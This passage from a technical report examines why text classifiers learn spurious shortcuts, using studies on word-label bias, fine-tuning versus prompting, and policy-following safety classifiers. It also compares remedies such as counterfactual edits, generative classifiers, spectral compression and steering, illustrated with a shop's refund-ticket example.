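If the collector discards about 18% of the negative texts that contain the word, 55% of the remaining texts that contain it are positive. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more texts in the same way leaves it at 55%.

A larger dataset does make the bias easier to detect. Let $\hat{p}$ be the observed share of positive labels among $n$ texts that contain the word. If the true share were 50%, chance would make $\hat{p}$ vary around that value with a standard deviation of

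$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

The test statistic $z$ is the number of these standard deviations between the observed share and 50%:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.5}{1/(2\sqrt{n})} = 2\sqrt{n}\,(\hat{p} - 0.5)$$

With a fixed bias, $\hat{p} - 0.5$ stays about the same as the dataset grows, so $z$ increases with the square root of $n$. A word that occurs with the positive label 55% of the time gives

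$$z = 2 \times 10 \times 0.05 = 1 \quad \text{for } n = 100, \qquad z = 2 \times 100 \times 0.05 = 10 \quad \text{for } n = 10{,}000$$

Chance often produces a $z$ of 1 but almost never a $z$ of 10. Since $n$ counts only texts that contain the word, the whole dataset must be much larger than 10,000 texts unless the word is very common.

More data removes accidental patterns but not systematic biases. If "kettle" appears in 55 positive reviews and 45 negative ones, and nothing in the way people wrote or collected the reviews caused this, the share of "kettle" reviews that are positive should move back towards 50% as more reviews arrive.

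Gardner and colleagues applied the test to all 28,000 words in SNLI, using a baseline of one third instead of 50% because the dataset has three labels. They set a strict threshold, since testing so many words would otherwise produce many false alarms. On a two-label task, an equally strict test would require a $z$ of about 5, which a 55% word reaches after about 2,500 occurrences. Far more words in SNLI exceeded the threshold than earlier methods had suggested, including very common ones with only a slight bias. Many fewer did in a random 24% of the data. Words in this smaller sample should have been about as biased on average, but they occurred less often, so the evidence of bias was weaker.

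Recruiting more writers helps if their habits differ, because the habits then tend to cancel out. It helps less when something influences all the writers in the same way, as SNLI's example about animals outdoors may have done.

Gardner and colleagues assume that every association between a single word and a label is spurious in tasks that require understanding language. That assumption is open to dispute. They acknowledge that "amazing" really is more common in positive reviews and that a practical system benefits from using it. Under this report's definition, an association is spurious only if it is not part of the intended rule, so the same word can be a valid clue in one task and a shortcut in another.

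### Does a detectable pattern affect the model?

A larger dataset also gives a model more evidence of the bias. Suppose the two possibilities are that texts with the word are positive 55% of the time or 50% of the time. By the log-odds calculation used earlier, 100 typical texts favour 55% by only about 1.65 to 1, but 10,000 favour it by more than $10^{21}$ to 1. This calculation treats the word as the only clue. If the rest of a review already lets the model classify it as positive, the word adds nothing. Finding a pattern in the data therefore does not show that a model relies on it.

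Gardner and colleagues tested fine-tuned models for reliance on single words by replacing one sentence of the input with a single word and leaving the other empty. For each label in SNLI, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was 7.9 to 14.7 points higher with the high-$z$ words than with the low-$z$ words. On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was 2.2 points. The smaller dataset may explain the smaller effect, but they also used a different model for RTE. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same word in a sentence.

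In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) edited ordinary sentences to test whether models rely on surface patterns. To find these patterns, a language model first read training texts without their labels, suggested patterns such as a negative word in the second sentence, and wrote a line of code to detect each one. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data then selected the patterns associated with a label.

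For each of these patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava check whether the classifier gives the associated label too often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong. If it does, they use a language model to make small edits that remove the pattern without changing the correct label. They count a clear fall in the classifier's probability for the associated label as evidence that it relies on the pattern.

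The method selected ten patterns in MNLI. Edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. Even a strong association can have little effect on a model. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but neither model relied on this pattern.

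In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. When a text contained several patterns, the language model removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern.

On film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 words and phrases strongly associated with positive or negative labels, and none had a detectable effect on BERT. They say they expected this because sentiment words express what the task measures, but that only explains why the words go with the label, not why removing them had no effect. A likelier reason is that the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the rest of the review still indicated the label. BERT evidently didn't depend on any one of these words, though it might still have been adding up positive and negative words instead of using the review's meaning.

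### How much do counterexamples help?

A model with enough weights can fit counterexamples to a shortcut without giving up the shortcut. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied overparameterised models, which have far more weights than they need to fit every training example. They found that making these models larger can raise their error on minority groups, the kinds of example on which the shortcut fails, even as their average error falls.

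Suppose the word "order" predicts the label for 950 of 1,000 training tickets in the shop's queue. A large model can use the keyword for those 950 and memorise the other 50. It then makes no mistakes on the training tickets, but what it memorised won't help with new exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues' analysis of a simpler, linear model suggests that training favours solutions that require memorising fewer examples. If the wording of a request is a noisier signal than the keyword, relying on the keyword may require less memorising than following the shop's own rule. Sagawa and colleagues ran their experiments on simulations and two image datasets, so the effect may differ when fine-tuning a language model.

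Pre-training seems to help with text. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied inference and paraphrase tasks on which models such as BERT had seemed more robust than earlier ones, and found that this advantage came from generalising from a few counterexamples in the training data. When counterexamples were very rare, the pre-trained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. In MNLI, the 261 pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut make up less than 0.1% of the training data.

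Some pre-trained models may learn more than others from the same few counterexamples. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT scored 52% on HANS and RoBERTa scored 74% after ordinary training on MNLI, where always answering "yes" on HANS would score 50%. They credit RoBERTa's stronger pre-training but did not vary pre-training separately.

### Do larger language models learn the same shortcuts?

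In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou and colleagues planted cues in the fine-tuning data and reversed them at test time. One task was to label short comments as neutral, amused, joyful or excited. In the training data, the word "honestly" appeared in none of the neutral comments, a third of the amused ones, two thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones. One test set kept this pattern and another reversed it, so the neutral comments had the word and the excited ones didn't. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent with this cue and others. In the beer reviews, the task was to predict the rating for how the beer felt in the mouth.

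| Task | Cue | Same pattern as in training | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | The word "honestly" | 91.4 | 20.3 |
| Emotions | "Honestly" or one of 14 synonyms | 91.0 | 50.2 |
| Emotions | Names a country or a city | 91.5 | 33.7 |
| Emotions | Formal or casual style | 89.1 | 30.2 |
| Emotions | In the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 73.7 | 18.7 |
| Beer reviews | Discusses aroma or appearance | 78.8 | 66.4 |
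| Beer reviews | Opinion of the aroma | 91.2 | 69.5 |

When the cue was the word "honestly", BERT's accuracy fell from 91% to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four labels. Style was almost as strong a cue. The countries and cities in the test set differed from those in training, so BERT had learned a category of names, not just specific names. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that larger models were not reliably more robust.

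In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) tested a more extreme cue by adding a marker to the start of every negative IMDB review in the training data and to none of the positive ones. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-0.5B classified about 87% of reviews correctly. Afterwards, it scored about 51% on a test set balanced so that the marker no longer predicted the label. A model that relied only on the marker would score 50%.

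Training may have favoured the marker because it predicted the training labels perfectly, while the model sometimes misjudged the reviews. Sun and Troitskii describe the marker as the only thing that fine-tuning could teach the model, but this explanation is less likely because the reviews still expressed an opinion, which the model could already recognise in most cases.

OPT-13B, by contrast, still followed the sentiment in most film reviews when Tang and colleagues planted a cue in its prompt. Fine-tuning could make models more prone to shortcuts than prompting does, but the amount of evidence for the cue could explain the difference equally well, because OPT had only four demonstrations and Qwen had a whole training set.

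Sun and Troitskii tested whether models rely less on shortcuts when fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. They used comments with toxicity labels, where mentions of certain groups of people often come with the label "toxic", and compared accuracy on comments that fit this pattern with accuracy on comments that don't. The gap was about as large with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, regardless of how many weights LoRA added.

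Training methods other than supervised fine-tuning can also be vulnerable to shortcuts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with DPO and KTO, two methods that train a model on judgements of which answers are good or bad. In one test, three Llama models were trained on data with a spurious cue and then had to follow instructions with small constraints. With the cue in 90% of the training examples, average accuracy was 32.9% for supervised fine-tuning, 37.1% for DPO and 39.9% for KTO. With the cue in only 10%, DPO's accuracy was slightly higher, at 40.1%. After supervised fine-tuning at the 90% level, the model with 70 billion parameters scored 31.4%, slightly below the 33.8% of the model with 3 billion. These differences are small and the task was not classification, so they are weak evidence about which method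 suits a classifier.

### Does fine-tuning generalise differently from prompting?

A model can generalize differently from the same texts depending on whether it is fine-tuned on them or given them in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using invented facts that Gemini 1.5 Flash could not have learned before. In one dataset, a sentence might name a fictional celebrity and then describe her as the director of a certain film. The test gave the description, and the model had to choose the right name from four.

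With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model got nearly every answer right. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, it got almost none right, although random guessing would score 25%. The dataset also contained other celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions. The fine-tuned model always chose one of those names, whatever the description. It had apparently learned which names tend to complete a sentence, a shortcut that works on the training texts.

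Prompting had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in other tests. When the facts were comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", prompted models were only somewhat better at inferring the reverse. They were much better at drawing a conclusion from two linked statements, but almost no better at inferring a category's properties from a single fact about where it belonged.

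Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to give a fine-tuned model some of the benefits of prompting. They put the training texts in a language model's prompt, asked it to write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The resulting model did about as well as the prompted one on the celebrity test, and better in many other tests. The added texts stated conclusions that the fine-tuned model had otherwise failed to draw, without introducing outside information. A shop could try something similar by asking a model to apply its written refund rule to borderline tickets. However, Lampinen and colleagues didn't test classification, and if the model misunderstood the rule, its mistakes would end up in the training data.

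Fine-tuning works better than in-context learning for learning a pattern from many examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings generated by an artificial grammar, either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. They then tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to strings that broke the grammar, including some that were only slightly wrong. This test avoids directly comparing raw probabilities between the two methods, since those depend on the prompt and the model's weights.

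Fine-tuning did better than prompting for most models on new strings from the same grammar. The two methods did equally well on strings from a different grammar, and both generalised only to grammars close to the original. Prompting results also varied more between models and depended on which symbols made up the strings, even when the grammar was the same.

These results are compatible, because drawing a conclusion from a stated fact is different from finding a pattern in hundreds of examples. A prompted model may be better at applying a written labelling rule, while inferring the rule from labelled texts is closer to learning a grammar. In a further test, the most relevant to classification, Ghosh and colleagues used MNLI and found that fine-tuning generalised better than prompting to out-of-distribution pairs, in agreement with an earlier study. Prompting therefore does not always prevent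 a model from learning the wrong rule from examples.

### What does a high test score show?

A shortcut can raise a classifier's score when the test texts come from the same source as the training texts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simple model, a trade-off between avoiding a spurious feature and minimising error on data like the training data. The classifier that scores best on such data may therefore be one that uses the shortcut.

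Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia based on how common it was there.

An average can also hide failures on data from the same source as the training data. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests on toxic comments, BERT averaged 92.6% accuracy after ordinary training. When they divided the comments by whether they were toxic and which of eight groups of people they mentioned, BERT's accuracy on its worst subset was only 59.0%. RoBERTa had resisted the shortcuts tested by HANS much better than BERT, but it scored only 55.7% on its own worst subset of toxic-comment data.

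When a trained classifier beats a prompted model on a benchmark, that is good evidence that the classifier will do well on similar texts, but not that it learned the intended rule.

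## What makes a classifier follow the intended rule?

If a shortcut fits the labelled texts as well as the intended rule does, more texts of the same kind can't lead a classifier to the rule. The remedies researchers have tested state the rule in words, add examples on which the shortcut fails, or change the training so that it rewards the shortcut less. Most reduce but don't eliminate mistakes on tests where the shortcut and the rule give different answers, and some lower accuracy on ordinary texts or introduce new shortcuts.

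### Giving the model the rule itself

An ordinary trained classifier has to infer the rule from texts that people labelled according to it, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. The models OpenAI released in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, instead take the rule as an input, in the form of a written policy. A developer supplies the policy and a text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a label. The developer can change the rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

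OpenAI first developed the approach for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. It trained the model on policy-labelling tasks with reinforcement learning, rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria for both labels, and short examples near the boundary between them. For the shop, a useful example would be a customer who wants a replacement rather than a refund. Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the models can handle about 10,000. Adding more policies to the same prompt lowers accuracy slightly.

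OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results, in per cent:

| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
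| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The first column is low because a model got credit for a text only if it was right under every policy in the prompt. If a prompt had five policies and mistakes were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% correct on each policy. The extra training clearly helped, since gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 13.8 points higher than the model it started from. It led the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking by much less, and was slightly behind it on ToxicChat.

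These scores don't show how much the models relied on the policy in the prompt. OpenAI trains its main reasoning models on its own safety policies, and the policies for both public datasets were OpenAI's or adapted from OpenAI's. A model could have done well partly by relying on what it already associated with unsafe content.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled texts can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The user guide says that classifiers trained on only thousands of examples will probably do better too. Neither document gives scores for this comparison, but it fits the general pattern that trained classifiers overtake prompted models once they have enough labelled examples.

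### Does the model apply the policy?

The earlier codebook tests showed that small models partly ignore definitions when label names suggest something else. A similar test works for policies. Suppose one of the shop's rules counts requests for store credit as refunds. If someone deletes only that rule, the label for a ticket asking for store credit should change from "refund" to "not refund".

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) deleted from safety policies only the rules that an unsafe text violated. The small model Qwen3-4B then changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons before answering did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply user-supplied policies, did so in only 36%.

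The 64% may make Qwen3-4B look better than it is. Its F1 with the full policy was only 26.9%, so it was probably bad at flagging unsafe texts, and this test is easier for a model that rarely answers "unsafe". The reasoning version is a fairer comparison because its F1 of 55.1% was close to DynaGuard's 56.6%. DynaGuard evidently based many verdicts on what the text looked like rather than on the rules supplied with it.

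DynaGuard's accuracy also depended on the order of the rules. It fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2% when the researchers rearranged them, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77%. Li, Zhao and Xiao conclude that specialised training weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. That may be right, but they didn't compare DynaGuard with the same model before that training.

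### Can training make a model depend on the policy?

A shortcut that ignores the policy gives a text the same label under every policy. If the training data include that text under two policies that require different labels, the shortcut gets one of the two wrong.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) built a training set on this principle. For each of seven subjects, such as hate speech, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects they also made small changes to these policies, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. They labelled the same texts under each policy and used the labelled texts to fine-tune Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

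On new texts and new variations of the policies, the resulting model had an F1 of 91% on hate speech and 90% on toxic speech, compared with 87% and 75% for GPT-4o. Both models scored 84% on Ethos, an outside hate-speech dataset. Two classifiers with fixed definitions of hate speech did almost as well on Ethos, scoring 83% and 82%, so it is a weak test of whether a model follows an unusual policy.

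The tests on new policy variations are more relevant. But Chakrabarti and colleagues didn't compare their model with one trained on the same amount of data without contradictory labels, so the gain could come partly from ordinary training on the task. The two lead authors also work for Zentropi, the company that released the model.

*SingGuard* (2026) uses a related method, recalculating a text's label when a new exemption makes the text acceptable or a broader rule makes it unacceptable. In *Shieldstral* (2026), a language model rewrites a harmless text so that it violates one category. The training data then pair the rewritten text with that category, where the answer is "yes", and with a neighbouring category, where the answer is "no". Because the text appears with both answers, the classifier can't use any odd phrasing from the rewriting to tell which answer is correct.

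### Can one instruction replace many fine-tuning examples?

Instructions can also go into the training data, so that the model no longer needs them in its prompt. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented Python functions that do arithmetic. They first trained a model on 100 functions, each with its code and worked examples, and then on the code of 100 other functions without any examples. At test time, the model had to work out the results of the second set of functions without having their code in the prompt.

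Qwen3-14B got 37% of the answers right. Training on the code alone, without the first stage, had little or no effect. After the first stage, training on one piece of code worked about as well as training on up to 100 examples of what the function does. This comparison doesn't count the first stage, which includes thousands of worked examples for other functions. An instruction in the prompt was also more reliable than one in the training data.

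In a further test, closer to the problem of shortcuts, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet, using examples dominated by a few shift values. The model did worse on shifts that were rare in the examples. Training on the cipher's program code gave more even results across shifts, and combining the code with the skewed examples gave the best results.

This may not carry over to classification, because the tasks involved code and artificial grammars. Models also learned the arithmetic functions better from code than from descriptions in ordinary language, which is how labelling rules are usually written. If it did carry over, a shop could combine its written rule with a set of unrepresentative tickets and get a better classifier than from either alone.

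### Changing what matters and keeping the rest

Better examples, such as counterfactual pairs, can eliminate a shortcut without stating the rule. A counterfactual pair consists of a text and an edited version that changes the feature that determines the label and as little else as possible. The edited version then gets the correct label.

The table shows how the shop and three possible shortcuts label the ticket "My order arrived smashed and I want my money back" and two edited tickets. The second edited ticket is based on the one about the £40 for a cancelled order.

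| Ticket | Shop's rule | Contains "order" | At least ten words | Mentions money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My order arrived smashed and I want my money back. | refund | refund | refund | refund |
| My order arrived smashed and I want a new one. | not refund | refund | refund | not refund |
| I cancelled this order on Monday. Thanks for sending my £40 back. | not refund | refund | refund | refund |

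The first edit eliminates both the keyword rule and the length rule. A classifier that looks for any mention of money still fits the six original tickets and the first edit. The second edit eliminates that classifier, because the customer mentions money but has already received it.

The person writing such an edit needs to know the shop's rule but not the shortcuts a classifier might use. Any shortcut that depends only on the unchanged parts of the ticket fails, even if nobody has thought of it. The opposite kind of edit keeps the label and changes a word that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "order" with "kettle", so the writer must already suspect that the classifier relies on "order".

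The edits also need to vary, because the pairs McCoy and colleagues added to their training data seemed to give BERT a new shortcut. If every edited ticket contains "a new one", that phrase becomes a shortcut for "not refund". Even varied edits may have a limited effect in a prompt. GPT-3 often kept relying on its default feature when Si and colleagues included counterexamples in the prompt.

### What is the risk of choosing examples after seeing the results?

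People often try several sets of demonstrations on the same labelled texts and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the shop tries 64 prompts on 100 tickets, and each would get 90% right in the long run. If their mistakes are independent, the best prompt will typically score about 96% on those tickets by luck. Real prompts tend to share mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, derive a limit on this optimism. They define the capacity $\kappa$ of a selection procedure as the amount of information about the data that can influence the final prompt. Choosing among $M$ fixed prompts gives a capacity of at most $\ln M$. If $k$ is the number of examples behind the reported score, the expected gap between that score and performance on new data is at most

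$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{2k}}$$

The score becomes less trustworthy as the choice of prompt depends more on the data, but averaging over more examples makes it more trustworthy. With 64 prompts, the limit is 14 points for 100 tickets and 4.6 points for 1,000. A large pool of labelled texts doesn't help if the score is computed from only a few of them.

Li and Long also prove that some selection procedures produce a gap about this large, so no general formula could guarantee a much smaller one. They tested their guarantees on BANKING77 with 64 ways of retrieving demonstrations, and they held in all 24,000 repetitions. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen prompt on labelled texts that weren't used to choose it.

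Testing on new tickets from the same queue corrects the score but doesn't reveal whether the classifier uses a shortcut. The test also needs tickets for which the shortcut and the intended rule give different labels, and some of these must not be used during selection.

### Changing how the model learns or answers

When nobody can write counterexamples, or the company must use the data it has, several methods instead change the training, the trained weights or the final answers.

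| Method | What it changes | Must someone know the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting rare groups | Exceptions count for more in training | Yes, to identify the exceptions |
| Training twice | Texts that a first model got wrong count for more | No |
| Generative classifier | The model learns to predict the text from the label | No |
| Spectral compression | Part of the fine-tuning change is dropped | Not to apply it, but to choose the amount as in the experiment |
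| Trajectory-guided steering | Some answers shift as the model produces them | No |

In the earlier example of 950 training tickets that fit the keyword rule and 50 that don't, reweighting could count each exception 19 times, making the keyword rule wrong on half of the weighted data. The extra weight would help little if a large model simply memorised the exceptions.

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared several methods that don't require knowledge of the shortcut. Their only text dataset was CivilComments, in which comments about certain groups of people are often labelled "toxic". They trained every model from scratch. The table shows each method's accuracy in per cent on all comments and on the subset where it did worst.

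| Method | All comments | Worst subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| Training twice | 89.2 | 55.6 |
| Equal sampling of the two labels | 90.1 | 58.1 |
| Generative classifier | 79.8 | 61.4 |

Equal sampling balances toxic and harmless comments but not the groups they mention, so the result doesn't show what reweighting could achieve if it used information about the groups.

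The generative classifier starts each training text with its label and learns to predict the words that follow. To classify a new text $x$, it calculates the probability of the whole text once for each label $y$:

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, y)$$

It then chooses the label with the highest total, as naive Bayes does when all labels are equally common, but without assuming that the words are independent.

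An ordinary classifier can stop learning much from a ticket once it can get the label right from the word "order". A generative classifier still has to predict the rest of the ticket, including the request for money. Li, Kumar and Pathak found support for this explanation in the size of the training updates. Updates from comments that fitted the shortcut quickly shrank towards zero in the ordinary model, but not in the generative one.

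They also trained the same architecture with the label at the end of the text instead of the beginning. It scored 91.4% overall but 35.7% on its worst subset, compared with 61.4% when the label came first. Since the models were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the training objective caused the difference. It is weaker evidence that the generative model avoids the shortcut, because a model that called more comments toxic could also do better on the worst subset and worse overall.

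Even the improved score of 61.4% leaves many mistakes. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests on toxic comments, BERT with ordinary fine-tuning did almost as well on its worst subset and had a much higher average accuracy. Pre-training may therefore give much of the same benefit without the loss in overall accuracy, although the two studies differ in other ways. The generative method also needs a separate calculation for every label, so it would need 77 per query on BANKING77.

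Generative classifiers aren't always better in theory either. In Li, Kumar and Pathak's simulations, they did better than the ordinary classifier when the intended feature consistently predicted the label, but the ordinary classifier did better on both typical examples and exceptions when that feature became noisier.

Spectral compression works on a model that someone has already fine-tuned. Sun and Troitskii take the change that fine-tuning made to each table of weights and break it into simple components:

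$$W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $\sigma_i$ measures the size of one component. The method keeps only the largest components and adds them back to the original weights. It is based on the idea that fine-tuning stores broad patterns of the task mostly in the large components and less consistent associations in the small ones.

Across three models and four datasets, this reduced the gap between typical examples and exceptions by 23 to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. (A 68% reduction is about threefold, less than the "up to five times" claimed in the paper's abstract.) Discarding components at random worked less well, so their size seems to matter.

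Users can apply the method without knowing the shortcut. But Sun and Troitskii chose what share of components to keep, usually 5 to 20%, by measuring the gap and picking the best result. A user who doesn't know the shortcut can't choose the share this way. Picking the best of several results on one test set also creates the optimistic bias that Li and Long describe. Part of the improvement may come from moving the model back towards its state before fine-tuning.

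Steering changes a model's answers without changing its weights. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B on the task of deciding whether hospital notes showed that a patient had each of 16 diseases. Changing one word that indicated the patient's gender changed 9.7% to 53.5% of the answers, depending on the disease, although gender was irrelevant to all 16 diagnoses.

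At each layer $\ell$ of the network, their method calculates how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No":

$$m_\ell = z_\ell[\text{Yes}] - z_\ell[\text{No}]$$

If an early layer and the last layer favour the same answer and the preference has grown enough, the method pushes the model further towards it. If both favour "Yes" but the preference has hardly grown, it pushes towards "No". In all other cases it makes no adjustment.

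This corrected 17.7% of the model's mistakes and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Because most answers were already correct, Sakib and colleagues' figures imply that overall accuracy rose only from about 87% to 88%. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected more mistakes (35.7%) but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong.

The share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes. The method used no information about gender as a shortcut. However, more than a third of the hypertension answers still depended on one irrelevant word, and the strength of the push needs adjusting for each model and dataset, which requires some labelled texts.

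### Combining a language model with a small classifier

A hybrid system can use a small classifier for most texts and a language model for the difficult ones. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select potentially relevant content for Safety Reasoner to examine. OpenAI tunes these classifiers to miss as little relevant content as possible, even if they pass on many harmless texts. In some product launches, safety reasoning still took up to 16% of the total computing power.

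When a filter chooses which texts reach a language model, the language model can't catch violations that the filter misses. If the filter passes on 95% of violations and the language model recognises 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Suppose a shop's filter for refund requests has learned to pass on only tickets that contain "order". The ticket "You billed me for a plan I never took, please pay me back" would never reach the language model, however well the written policy describes refunds. Changing the policy doesn't change the filter, so someone may have to retrain it.

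Sending only uncertain cases to the language model, as Castillo-López and colleagues did, can also miss mistakes. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can be very confident when it is wrong, and those cases are then not sent to the language model.

Language models can also label the data for a smaller model. Chakrabarti and colleagues did this with SafetyKit, a labelling tool based on GPT-4. They had a language model reword each policy, labelled the same texts under both wordings, and manually reviewed only the texts whose labels differed. They then clarified the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

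This saves a lot of work and finds ambiguous wording, but it misses mistakes that the labelling model makes under both wordings. Suppose the model mislabels 10% of texts under each wording, including 8% that it mislabels under both. The two sets of labels then differ on 4% of texts. Reviewers can correct those, but the other 8% go into the training data with the wrong label. If these errors result from a shortcut in the labelling model, the small classifier can learn that shortcut, just as it would learn the habits of human annotators.

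Test labels from the same process would hide the problem, because a classifier that repeated the tool's mistakes would be marked correct. Reviewing some of the texts on which the labels agree would reveal it. In this example, a random sample of 200 such texts should contain about 17 mistakes.
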